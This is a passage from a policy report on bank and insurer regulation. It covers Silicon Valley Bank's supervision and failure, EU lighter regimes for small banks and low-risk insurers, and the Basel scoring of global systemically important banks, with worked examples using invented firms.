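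Both studies support giving more supervisory hours to larger banks, but neither supports a sudden jump at $100 billion, since a bank does not become much more dangerous when it crosses that threshold.

### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows its examiners

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to about $210 billion at the end of 2022. During a boom in venture capital, its clients deposited more money, and the bank put much of it into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities, which carry little risk of default but lose market value when interest rates rise. About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The most detailed account of SVB's supervision is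 the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

By the end of 2017, examiners and SVB's managers had begun to discuss moving the bank to the large-bank portfolio, which then covered banks with at least $50 billion in assets. After Congress raised the thresholds for enhanced standards in 2018, the Fed raised the portfolio's threshold to $100 billion. SVB stayed with the regional examiners, and its managers stopped preparing for the move. The Fed estimated that the change delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years.

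The regional team's hours fell while the bank grew:

| Year | Assets at year-end | Hours the model suggested | Hours spent | Hours per $1bn of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | almost $70bn | 4,870 | 7,919 | about 113 |
| 2020 | $113bn | 3,920 | 6,872 | about 61 |
| 2022, in the large-bank portfolio | about $210bn | not applicable | 24,719 | about 118 |

The model was meant to save effort on low-risk banks. Officials told the Federal Reserve OIG that the model's designers had built it for community banks and had never tested it on regional ones. The suggested hours for SVB were 50 a year on liquidity, about 1% of the total, and at least 70% of the total on credit, the risk that borrowers will not repay. The examiners spent more time than suggested, but some believed they had to stay close to the model's figures, which one interviewee called "a detrimental handcuff". Supervisors used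 the same methods for a bank with $10 billion in assets as for one with $95 billion.

In their March 2019 report, examiners described SVB's funding as concentrated and potentially volatile, but they gave its liquidity the top rating, 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, because the bank had plenty of cash and securities. They kept that rating in the next two reports. When the pandemic began in 2020, the Fed classed SVB as low-risk because technology firms were suffering less than hotels and restaurants, and it cancelled five planned exams of the bank.

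SVB's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020. Its move to the large-bank portfolio depended on its four-quarter average, which reached $100 billion in the second quarter of 2021, according to the Federal Reserve OIG. The Fed's review dates the move to February. By June SVB had about $161 billion. The San Francisco Fed had asked in March 2021 for 12 more staff, but the new team was not complete until August 2022. Supervisors could have prepared earlier, but they told the Fed's reviewers that senior officials in Washington did not want them to impose the stricter standards before SVB was legally subject to them. Staff described the change as a "cliff effect".

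The new examiners soon reached a harsher view. In late 2021 they found basic flaws in how SVB planned for a loss of deposits. They considered lowering its ratings but waited to collect more evidence, partly because their colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. In May 2022 they told SVB that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all ineffective. They lowered its ratings in August. Officials were still drafting an informal enforcement agreement when the bank failed.

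SVB also lacked a chief risk officer for most of 2022. Both the bank and its supervisors had concluded that the existing officer was not experienced enough for a large bank. She left in April, and the search for a successor lasted until December. A committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran risk management in the meantime. The enhanced standards required SVB to have a chief risk officer, and supervisors could have cited a violation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, they decided not to because the bank was actively looking for one. Even a clear legal duty of this kind can have little effect if nobody enforces it.

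Interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. SVB expected them to fall again and removed its hedges against further rises. Its unrealised losses on securities it planned to hold to maturity grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, nearly as much as its $15.5 billion of equity. Fed surveillance staff had flagged the problem in June 2022, but the examiners put governance first and scheduled a full review of interest-rate risk for May 2023.

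SVB had failed by then. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion of its total deposits of about $166 billion, and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed SVB that day. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later estimated the loss to its insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

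SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, not counting four on consumer protection. The Federal Reserve's list of them indicates what examiners had been looking at. At least a dozen concerned technology and data security, six concerned liquidity, and only one, from November 2022, concerned how the bank modelled interest-rate risk.

### What the older liquidity rules would have required

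The liquidity coverage ratio tests whether a bank could survive a month of heavy withdrawals:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows in a 30-day stress period

High-quality liquid assets are cash and securities that a bank can sell quickly, such as government bonds. The ratio of these assets to expected outflows must be at least 100%. A bank with $45 billion of these assets and expected outflows of $50 billion would have a ratio of 90%, so it would have to add $5 billion of these assets or rely less on funding that could be withdrawn.

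SVB did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio under the 2019 rules. The earlier rules applied the full ratio to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB never reached the asset threshold, but it passed the foreign exposure threshold in the second quarter of 2020, so it would have had to meet the full ratio. The Federal Reserve estimated from the bank's own reports that SVB would have been about 9% short (about $8 billion) in December 2022 and about 17% short (about $14 billion) in February 2023. It would have fallen short in every month the Fed examined, with shortfalls ranging from 3% or less in March and November 2022 to 27% in September 2022.

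Filling the gap would not have given SVB enough cash to pay every customer who wanted to withdraw. The February figures imply that the formula assumed outflows of about $80 billion over a month, but customers asked for $142 billion in two days. If the ratio would have saved the bank, it would have done so earlier, by forcing managers to hold more liquid assets, practise turning them into cash and publish the ratio every quarter. Publishing poor figures might have made the bank change course in 2022, or it might have started the run sooner.

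The estimate also assumes that SVB would have run its business the same way under different rules. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that the bank might have held more liquid assets, or kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the requirement.

The older capital rules would have changed less. They would have made SVB deduct unrealised losses on the securities it was willing to sell, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%. That ratio would still have been well above the minimum, and it would have left out the much larger losses on securities SVB planned to hold to maturity. Stress tests might have mattered more. Under the older rules, the Fed would have run its first one on SVB in 2020, instead of 2024 under the 2019 rules.

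In 2022, SVB was required to run a quarterly liquidity stress test of its own design, and it did not hold enough liquid assets to pass. The test therefore produced a warning even under the lighter regime, which makes it harder to blame the bank's failure on missing rules alone.

### How much to blame on the lighter tier

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's own review, which appeared seven weeks after the failure. The reviewers blamed SVB's board and managers first, and then the supervisors, who underestimated the bank's weaknesses and were slow to act on those they found (Federal Reserve, 2023). The reviewers also blamed the 2018 law, the 2019 "tailoring" rule that created the four categories, and a change of culture under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. Staff recalled pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising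 them, though no written policy required this.

In September 2023, the Federal Reserve OIG agreed about the managers and gave four reasons why the regional examiners had not kept up with SVB. One was that banks below $100 billion no longer faced enhanced standards, which officials had taken as a message to supervise them much less intensely. The others were too few hours, a lack of experience with large banks, and the pandemic pause in exams. The OIG did not blame a change of culture under Quarles.

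The law firm Davis Polk concluded from this difference that the OIG blamed tailoring only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The firm argued that tougher rules for banks above $100 billion would therefore do nothing to prevent another such failure, and would push mid-sized banks to merge to spread the cost. In a 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators treated both reviews as findings against the 2019 rule.

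Davis Polk is right about where the OIG directed its criticism, but the OIG did not say that tailoring did no harm above $100 billion. It was examining the supervision of SVB and did not recalculate which requirements the bank would have missed under the older rules. The Fed's reviewers did, and found that the framework was weaker at every size SVB passed through. In the OIG's own account of the late handover, the threshold also played a role after SVB passed $100 billion, because supervisors were trying not to apply the new standards too soon.

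In the Fed's review, staff were judging their own agency, and may have found it easier to blame the rules and a former official than their colleagues. The OIG had more time and independence, but it relied heavily on interviews with people who already knew that SVB had failed. The Fed's arithmetic on the liquidity ratio is sound, but neither review could establish whether SVB would have survived under the old rules.

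Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, used an early version of the research on supervisory hours to argue that a bank's failure alone reveals almost nothing about the quality of its supervision, because even a prudent bank with good supervisors can fail through bad luck. SVB's examination files provide much more evidence. They show that examiners saw most of the governance problems but failed to press them, and that they largely missed the danger from interest rates.

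That miss came after the hours had more than tripled. The Federal Reserve OIG found that large-bank examiners tended to focus on a bank's risk management processes and pay too little attention to its financial results. Quarles has said that he urged supervisors to focus on interest-rate and liquidity risk instead of routine matters, and he considered the 31 findings proof that they had ignored him. The findings give him some support, although there is no public record of what he told them. The lighter tier explains fairly well why a stronger team arrived late, but not why that team focused on the wrong things.

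### Banks that grow faster than their tier

SVB was the first bank to move from the regional to the large portfolio since the enhanced standards began, and the Fed had no procedure for such a move. Part of the problem was that a four-quarter average lags behind a bank's actual size, and the lag is greater when the bank grows faster. The period a bank gets to comply with new duties adds to the delay.

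Suppose two banks reach average assets of $100 billion, and both must comply one year later. One grows 2% a quarter and the other 15%, about SVB's pace from the end of 2019 to the end of 2021.

| Quarterly growth | Actual assets when the average reaches $100bn | Assets when the duties start a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about $103bn | about $111bn |
| 15% | about $122bn | about $213bn |

When the duties start, the slow-growing bank is only slightly over the threshold, while the fast-growing one has more than twice the assets at which lawmakers wanted the duties to apply. This is close to what happened to SVB, whose stricter liquidity risk management duties began in the third quarter of 2022, when it had more than $200 billion in assets. Averaging and grace periods therefore give the most relief to the banks whose controls are most likely to be falling behind.

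One San Francisco Fed official suggested bringing in large-bank expertise when a growing bank reaches $75 billion. A bank growing 2% a quarter would then take more than three and a half years to reach $100 billion, but one growing 15% a quarter would take about six months, and the Fed took well over a year to staff SVB's new team. An earlier size trigger therefore helps least when a bank is growing fastest. A trigger based on growth itself, or on a bank's own forecasts, would suit the problem better. When SVB crossed the threshold, it was forecasting further growth and planning an acquisition, so supervisors had the information they needed.

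In response to the Federal Reserve OIG, the Fed agreed in 2023 to write guidance on these transitions, consider joint exams by regional and large-bank examiners, and review its use of the model for regional banks. It set a deadline of the end of 2024.

### The Fed's 2026 reorganisation

Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, had been calling for an outside review of the SVB failure since June 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier internal review as expedited and limited in scope. The Fed hired Starling Trust Sciences for the new review. In June 2026, another letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) alleged that the firm had a significant conflict of interest, citing a report on supervision that Starling had published in April.

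Bowman announced the initial findings in September. They attributed SVB's collapse partly to a "culture of risk aversion" among Fed supervisors and to decision-making spread across too many people, and not to deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Campbell (2026) reported in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that this preliminary stage assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. The findings are therefore better understood as a new judgment on known evidence, and they conflict with the Fed's own 2023 judgment of much the same record.

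In June Bowman finished restructuring the Fed's oversight unit, a change that PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026) described as a shift towards core financial risks. In October she announced five supervisory regions, each with one head responsible for all supervision within it. They will replace the present arrangement, in which each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks runs supervision in its own district. 杨's *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman：重组区域架构并调整资产门槛* reported that Reserve Bank employees will still do the work, but the Reserve Bank presidents' oversight role will change. Bowman also plans to use fewer committees. She said committees had given examiners a way to avoid responsibility and little reason to act quickly.

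The SVB record supports some of this. The 2021 decision to delay the downgrade involved the bank's own team, a national committee, Reserve Bank staff and officials in Washington, and the enforcement agreement was still passing between offices when SVB failed. A single regional head could settle such questions faster and move experienced examiners to a growing bank before it changed supervisory portfolio. But the Fed has been cutting supervisory staff under Bowman, and the two studies of examiner hours suggest that fewer hours would make banks riskier unless the remaining examiners use their time much better. In testimony published on 30 November, Bowman again cited the new review as a basis for the restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

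## Lighter governance rules for small banks and low-risk insurers in Europe

The Fed's four categories cover only the largest US banks, those with at least $100 billion in assets. The European Union also has a category for small banks. The Basel Committee wrote its standards for internationally active banks, but the EU applies them to every bank and lightens some duties for "small and non-complex institutions". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/876* (2019) added the definition of these institutions to the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main rulebook for banks, as Article 4(1)(145). The definition covers a bank's activities as well as its size because, according to the preamble, size alone does not determine how risky a bank is.

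### Nine conditions for a small bank

A bank qualifies only if it meets all nine conditions:

- It is not a "large institution", a term with its own definition.
- Its assets averaged €5 billion or less over the previous four years. A member state may set a lower ceiling.
- It has no duty to plan for its own rescue or winding-up, or only a simplified one.
- Its trading book, the securities and other positions it holds for trading, is small.
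- Derivatives held for trading are at most 2% of its total on- and off-balance-sheet assets, and all derivatives at most 5%.
- More than 75% of its assets, and more than 75% of its liabilities, relate to business within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).
- It does not use its own internal models to calculate regulatory requirements, with an exception for some subsidiaries.
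- It has not told its supervisor that it objects to the classification.
- Its supervisor has not excluded it after analysing its size, interconnectedness, complexity or risk profile.

A bank is a "large institution" if it is systemically important globally or nationally, is among the three largest banks in its country, or has at least €30 billion in assets. Many banks fit neither the large nor the small category.

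An EU bank must meet nine conditions to get relief and loses it by failing any one of them, just as one high figure is enough to put a US bank in a stricter category. The two approaches differ in which banks face the extra tests. US banks too small for the four categories never face them, whereas an EU bank with €1 billion in assets loses its small status if 30% of those assets are outside the European Economic Area.

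The four-year average lets a fast-growing bank count as small after its assets have passed the threshold. If a bank's assets over four years were €2 billion, €3 billion, €5 billion and €8 billion, the average would be €4.5 billion, and the bank would still count as small. Silicon Valley Bank benefited from a similar lag, even though its average covered only four quarters.

The supervisor's power to exclude a bank could correct for this, if supervisors use it. *Recommendation of the European Central Bank of 15 July 2025* (2025) calls for national authorities to reconsider a bank's small status once they have classed it as high-risk for more than four quarters in a row. This trigger is slow and depends on the authorities having already noticed the risk. Examiners gave Silicon Valley Bank good ratings while it was growing fastest.

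### Which duties the small status changes

Being classed as small mainly reduces what a bank must publish and report to its supervisor. The European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, found in its *Study of the Cost of Compliance with Supervisory Reporting Requirements* (2021) that small banks report about a tenth as many data points as large ones. Small banks can also use a simplified version of the net stable funding ratio, which tests whether a bank has reliable long-term funding for its assets.

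The main governance duties in the Capital Requirements Directive depend on whether a bank is "significant" in its size, internal organisation and activities. A significant bank must have a separate risk committee made up of board members with no executive role. Its directors may hold at most one executive and two non-executive board seats, or four non-executive seats. A bank that is not significant may combine its risk and audit committees if its supervisor agrees.

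Whether a bank needs a dedicated head of risk also depends on the nature, scale and complexity of its business. The *Risk Committee* section of the PRA Rulebook, which put this part of the directive into UK rules, requires the head of risk to be an independent senior manager. The risk function must be able to warn the board without going through management. If a bank's business does not justify a separate appointment, the directive lets another senior person do the job, provided they have no conflict of interest.

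"Significant" has a different meaning here than in the ECB's list of banks that it supervises directly. In an early answer to a question about risk committees, the EBA acknowledged that EU law did not define the word and told member states to apply their own criteria. Its guidelines on internal governance later partly defined it, so that systemically important banks always count as significant and national law or the national supervisor can add others. In Ireland, for example, banks that the authorities deem significant are subject to separate rules on directorships and risk committees, which the legal information service Better Regulation reproduces.

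A lender with €7 billion in assets and a simple business may have to report more than a small bank does but still not need a separate risk committee, while a similar lender in another member state may need one. A bank can tell much more easily whether it needs a risk committee under the US rule, which sets an asset threshold. The European approach can take account of a bank's business, but it lets supervisors in different countries treat similar banks differently.

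### What compliance costs

The EBA asked banks to estimate their costs for 2018 to 2020, and 251 of them supplied usable figures.

| Group | Banks | Median compliance cost, share of assets | Average compliance cost, share of assets | Median share of that cost spent on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and non-complex | 163 | 0.07% | 1.03% | 71% |
| Medium | 49 | 0.04% | 0.56% | 60% |
| Large | 39 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 49% |

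The median small bank spends more than twice as much on compliance, relative to its assets, as the median large bank. The average small bank in the European Economic Area has about €750 million in assets, so compliance at 0.07% of assets would cost it roughly €520,000 a year. The averages in the table are much less useful, because a few extreme answers can pull them far above the medians. One small bank put its compliance costs at 37% of its assets, which is hard to believe.

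Even the medians may be too high, because the survey was voluntary and the EBA thought that banks with high costs were more likely to respond. The sample of small banks was also skewed toward Germany, which had 98 of the 163. Unlike Alvero, Ando and Xiao in the United States, the EBA did not check the estimates against banks' behaviour.

The EBA estimated that its reporting rules cost small banks about €1.2 billion a year in total. It made 25 recommendations, such as dropping some liquidity and collateral forms for small banks. The EBA (2021) expected these recommendations to reduce reporting costs by 15% to 24%, saving small banks between €188 million and €288 million.

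If reporting makes up around 70% of a small bank's compliance costs, governance and all other compliance work make up the remaining 30%. Reporting is therefore the obvious place to save money. Exempting more banks from risk committees would probably save them relatively little, though the study did not measure the cost of committees separately.

### The new regime for low-risk insurers

Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers, has always required supervisors to apply it in proportion to an insurer's risks, but for years it did not define which insurers qualified for lighter treatment. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2025), described the result as limited and inconsistent. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) replaces much of the supervisors' discretion with a defined class of "small and non-complex undertakings". It also raises the size below which insurers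 are exempt from Solvency II.

The criteria differ by type of business. A life insurer may have at most €1 billion in technical provisions, the money it sets aside to pay future claims. The capital it needs against changes in interest rates may not exceed 5% of those provisions. A non-life insurer, which covers risks such as fires and car accidents, may collect at most €100 million a year in premiums. Both also face limits on investment risk, foreign business and the risks they take over from other insurers. An insurer with substantial life and non-life business must meet both sets of criteria.

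Some insurers cannot qualify whatever their figures, including any that use an internal model to calculate their capital requirement and most parents of insurance groups. Captive insurers, which cover only the risks of the corporate group they belong to, can qualify more easily.

To get the status, an insurer must show its supervisor that it has met the criteria for two financial years in a row and declare that it plans no strategic change in the next three years that would make it fail them. It gets the status automatically unless the supervisor objects within two months. The supervisor can object only if the insurer fails the criteria, fails its capital requirement, or holds more than 5% of the national life or non-life market. A bank supervisor has much more freedom, since it can exclude a bank because of its risk profile or its connections to other firms.

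An insurance supervisor can later ask a small insurer to give up one or more of the concessions if it has serious concerns about the insurer's capital, governance or changing risks. An insurer that does not qualify as small can ask for individual concessions, but it needs approval before using them.

The governance concessions are more specific than those for banks:

| Duty | Ordinary insurer | Small and non-complex insurer |
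|---|---|---|
| Heads of risk management, actuarial work, compliance and internal audit | Four different people | One person may hold the first three posts; internal audit must stay separate |
| Own risk and solvency assessment | Every year | At least every two years |
| Review of written governance policies | Every year | At least every five years |
| Outside audit of the published balance sheet | Required | Not required, unless the member state decides otherwise |

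The own risk and solvency assessment is an insurer's analysis of its risks and the capital it needs to bear them. Even a small insurer must repeat it without delay after a significant change in its risks, and the supervisor can require it more often.

Letting one person hold several posts is the concession with the clearest drawback. An actuary helps decide how much money an insurer must set aside for claims, and a risk manager should challenge that figure. If one person does both jobs, the figure may go unchallenged until the internal audit. The directive allows the combination only if the insurer manages conflicts of interest and the person can still do each job properly. It also allows that person to sit on the board.

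Member states must put the directive into national law by 29 January 2027 and apply it from the following day. In April 2026, EIOPA (2026) published instructions on which reported figures to use in the test. EIOPA expects the new regime to free supervisors to spend more time on complex and risky insurers.

### One insurer goes through the test

Tarn Mutual is an invented insurer that covers homes and cars and sells some credit insurance, which pays a business when its customers default. It does not use an internal model. Its 2026 figures are as follows.

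| Criterion | Limit | Tarn Mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and expenses as a share of premiums, three-year average | Below 100% | 99% (96%, 103% and 98%) |
| Non-life premiums | €100m | €80m |
| Premiums from other member states | Below €20m or 10% of the total | €6m (7.5%) |
| Premiums from aviation, shipping, transport, credit and surety insurance | 30% of non-life premiums | €20m (25%) |
| Capital needed for investment risks | 20% of investments | €27m of €150m (18%) |
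| Reinsurance accepted from other insurers | 50% of premiums | €8m (10%) |
| Solvency capital requirement | Met | Met |

Tarn Mutual passes every test. If it also passed in 2025, it can notify its supervisor on 1 March 2027. Supervisors have four months instead of two for requests made in the first six months of the new regime, so the insurer gets its new status at the start of July unless the supervisor objects or approves sooner. But if the national non-life market were only €1.2 billion, Tarn Mutual would hold almost 7% of it, and the supervisor could refuse.

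Now suppose that storms in 2027 push claims and expenses to 105% of premiums. The three-year average rises to 102%, above the limit. Tarn Mutual must tell its supervisor, but it loses its status only if it fails two years in a row. If the 2028 figure is 94%, the average falls to 99% and the insurer keeps its status. If the 2028 figure is 100%, the average is 101%, and the insurer must meet the full requirements from 2029.

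This rule protects an insurer from losing its status over one bad year. It also means an insurer can lose its concessions after a run of losses, when it has the least money to spend on new staff and reports. Still, an insurer that keeps paying out more than it earns in premiums needs closer attention, and a test of size alone would miss it.

### The UK regime and the ECB's proposals

The UK has gone further for its small banks since it left the EU. Banks can opt into its regime for "small domestic deposit takers" if they have up to £20 billion in assets, do most of their lending in the UK, trade little and do not use internal models for credit risk. That ceiling covers many banks that the EU would class as mid-sized. The UK simplified its risk-weighted capital requirements but kept them, whereas the US and Swiss options let small banks use an unweighted ratio instead.

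The ECB cited all three countries when it proposed a simpler EU regime in December 2025. According to the ECB's *Simplification of the European prudential regulatory, supervisory and reporting framework* (2025), EU relief for small banks is limited by comparison, because it concentrates on reporting and leaves the Basel capital requirements in place. The ECB proposed raising the €5 billion ceiling, without naming a new figure, and applying a single set of capital requirements to small banks. The new requirements would be more conservative to make up for their simplicity. Banks could still opt out, and supervisors could still exclude risky ones. The ECB did not propose a special regime for mid-sized banks.

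The same proposal would align governance rules more closely with the small-bank definition. It calls for simpler, uniform rules across member states on risk committees, risk functions, boards, pay and outsourcing, which would reduce the national differences caused by the undefined word "significant". The EBA's revised governance guidelines, however, add duties. *Guidelines on internal governance*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes a much broader risk framework that now includes environmental, social and technology risks.

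The ECB cannot change the law itself. It sent its recommendations to the European Commission, which was preparing a report, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB Governing Council proposes simplification of EU banking rules* (2025). Germany's bank supervisor and central bank had made a joint proposal for small banks earlier in 2025. *Simplification of regulations for small banks* (2026), from KZBS, the association of Poland's cooperative banks, still described both the ECB's recommendations and the German plan as proposals in March 2026.

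### When small firms fail together

Lighter rules for small firms are based on the assumption that each one can fail without doing much damage to others. That may be wrong if many fail at once. Small lenders often have similar customers, funding and investments, so one shock can hit them all. In the US savings and loan crisis, more than a thousand mortgage lenders, most of them small, failed between 1986 and 1995. Many had financed long-term, fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits, so rising interest rates hurt them all.

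This matters more in some European countries than in others. The EBA counted 2,792 small and non-complex banks, which made up 62% of all banks in the European Economic Area and held 11% of the assets. They held 0.04% of bank assets in Denmark but 33% in Germany, or about €1.5 trillion. Many German savings and cooperative banks also belong to schemes whose members support one another in trouble. These schemes can handle a few weak banks at a time, but they help much less if most members are weak.

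Defenders of lighter rules can reply that several small failures still do less harm than one large one. The 2018 Fed staff estimate supports them, but it compared one large bank with only five smaller ones, which is very different from a crisis among hundreds of similar lenders.

EU law deals with the danger only in part. Insurance supervisors may excuse insurers from some detailed or frequent reporting only if the excused firms together hold no more than 20% of the national life or non-life market. The governance concessions and the small-bank definition have no such collective limit. Supervisors can also require insurers to analyse market-wide dangers such as herding, where many firms buy or sell the same assets at once, but small insurers are exempt. A small insurer could probably learn little about the whole market by itself, so the exemption is sensible as long as the supervisor does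 the analysis instead. The supervisor needs data from the small firms to do that.

The objection is therefore stronger against lighter capital and reporting rules than against lighter governance rules. A thousand banks could each have a risk committee, and every committee could approve the same kind of loan. Higher capital would help the banks absorb the losses, and good reporting would let a supervisor see that they were all taking the same risk. In its proposal, the ECB asks for more conservative capital rules to limit contagion, along with a credible way to handle failing small banks. For insurers, EIOPA must report to the Commission by 31 January 2030 on how the new criteria have affected policyholders and financial stability.

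## Scoring global banks for systemic importance, and whether AI developers could be scored the same way

Each year the Basel Committee scores the largest banks to estimate how much harm each one's failure would do to others. A bank that reaches a cut-off score becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and must hold more capital than other banks.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains that a bank maximising its own profit ignores the losses its failure would impose on others, and that its lenders do less to restrain it if they expect a government rescue. The Committee therefore scores the impact of a bank's failure but not its likelihood, so a careful bank and a reckless one get the same score if they do the same amount of the same business.

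### How the score works

The method uses 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20% of the score:

- **Size** is a bank's total exposures, including those off its balance sheet.
- **Cross-border activity** covers claims on foreigners and liabilities to them, as two separate indicators.
- **Interconnectedness** covers lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, and the securities the bank has issued.
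- **Substitutability** covers services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere: holding securities for investors (custody), making payments, underwriting new shares and bonds, and trading.
- **Complexity** covers derivatives traded directly between two parties ("over the counter"), securities the bank holds for trading or may sell, and "Level 3" assets, which are so rarely traded that the bank has to estimate their value.

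The Committee turns each indicator into a share of the total for a sample of banks:

indicator score = bank's amount ÷ sample total × 10,000

A bank with 3% of the sample's payments scores 300 on that indicator. The Committee calls these units basis points, but this report calls them points to avoid confusion with the basis points in which regulators quote capital requirements. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world, the previous year's G-SIBs and any banks that national supervisors add.

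Calder Bank is an invented bank that specialises in custody. The sample totals are real figures for the end of 2024, from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

| Category | Indicator | Calder (€bn) | Sample total (€bn) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 1,400 | 112,282 | 124.7 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims | 450 | 26,525 | 169.7 |
| | Liabilities | 400 | 21,778 | 183.7 |
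| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 200 | 11,305 | 176.9 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 300 | 11,117 | 269.9 |
| | Securities outstanding | 250 | 20,204 | 123.7 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 46,000 | 227,864 | 2,018.7 |
| | Payments | 300,000 | 3,448,906 | 869.8 |
| | Underwriting | 100 | 9,105 | 109.8 |
| | Trading volume, fixed income | 3,000 | 242,670 | 123.6 |
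| | Trading volume, equities and other | 3,000 | 250,876 | 119.6 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 18,000 | 715,872 | 251.4 |
| | Level 3 assets | 5 | 756 | 66.1 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 75 | 4,445 | 168.7 |

In four of the categories, the category score is the plain average of the indicators. Calder gets 124.7 for size, 176.7 for cross-border activity, 190.2 for interconnectedness and 162.1 for complexity. In the substitutability category, custody and payments count for a third each, and underwriting and trading for a sixth each. Averaging the two trading figures gives 121.6, so the category score is:

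(2,018.7 + 869.8) ÷ 3 + (109.8 + 121.6) ÷ 6 = 1,001.4

The Committee caps this category at 500, so Calder's overall score is:

(124.7 + 176.7 + 190.2 + 500 + 162.1) ÷ 5 = 230.7, which rounds to 231

Without the cap, Calder's score would be 331. The Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability had more influence than it intended on the scores of banks that dominate custody, payments or underwriting. But the cap means that Calder, which holds a fifth of the sample's custody assets, could double that share without raising its score, even though customers would then find it even harder to replace. The Committee has said it wants an alternative that would let it remove the cap.

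A score of 130 or more makes a bank a G-SIB. The Committee then places it in a bucket that sets how much extra common equity it must hold, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Common equity is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) gives the number of banks in each bucket in the November 2026 list.

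| Bucket | Score | Extra common equity | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

If Calder has €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, being in bucket 2 means it needs €6 billion of extra common equity. Without the cap, it would be in bucket 3 and need €8 billion. The top bucket is meant to deter growth. If a bank outgrows it, the Committee will add another with a higher surcharge.

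Supervisors can override the result only in exceptional cases. They may add a bank that scores below 130 or move a bank to another bucket, but they must support the change with evidence about the impact of the bank's failure, not its chance of failing. Under the Committee's rules, a bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement than to raise it, while foreign supervisors need a stronger case to raise it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, makes the final decision with national authorities.

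The surcharge takes effect long after the activity that caused it. BNP Paribas moved from bucket 2 to bucket 3 in the November 2026 list, based on its figures for the end of 2025. The 2% requirement will apply from 1 January 2028, according to the bank's press release in 24matins' *Notification 2026 de l’ACPR relative au classement de BNP Paribas* (2026). This two-year lag is longer than the one that helped Silicon Valley Bank.

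### Shrinking at the end of the year

Most of these indicators are amounts on a single day, usually 31 December. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days, a practice called window dressing. Calder needs to lose only two points to drop into bucket 1. If it cuts its over-the-counter derivatives by 10% on 31 December, that indicator falls from 251.4 to 226.3 points and its overall score falls to 229. It then needs €2 billion less common equity, and it can rebuild the positions in January.

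The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) cites several studies of the practice. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) and Behn and colleagues (2022) found evidence that some G-SIBs, in the United States and elsewhere, report lower amounts at year-end than at other times. The drop could be innocent, because financial markets are quiet in late December. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) help to rule this out by comparing US G-SIBs with other US banks, which have the same quiet season but are not subject to the surcharge. On average, the G-SIBs cut their over-the-counter derivatives by more. However, G-SIBs include the biggest derivatives dealers, whose business may slow more in December for other reasons.

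How much a cut lowers a bank's surcharge depends heavily on the bank's starting score. The same 10% cut would not lower Calder's surcharge if its score were 280, because Calder would stay in bucket 2. Besides reducing the capital banks must hold, these cuts may make it harder for other firms to borrow or trade when several of the largest banks pull back in the same week. The Fed cites research linking year-end patterns to such disruptions.

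Averaging removes most of the reward for cutting derivatives only on the last day of the year. If regulators averaged Calder's derivatives over about 250 business days, a 10% cut on the last day would lower its score by less than a hundredth of a point. To reach bucket 1, Calder would have to keep its derivatives 10% lower for about nine months of the year. A cut that long would be a real reduction in its business, which the surcharge is meant to encourage.

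### The second US method

The Federal Reserve uses the Basel method, which it calls method 1, to decide which US banks are global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). Each G-SIB then calculates a second score using a different formula, method 2, and must meet the higher of the two resulting capital surcharges.

First, it replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding. The score for this category is the bank's weighted short-term funding divided by its risk-weighted assets, multiplied by 350. A bank with $100 billion of such funding and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets gets 70 points. If riskier loans raise its risk-weighted assets to $700 billion, its score falls to 50, although it would have to repay just as much in a run.

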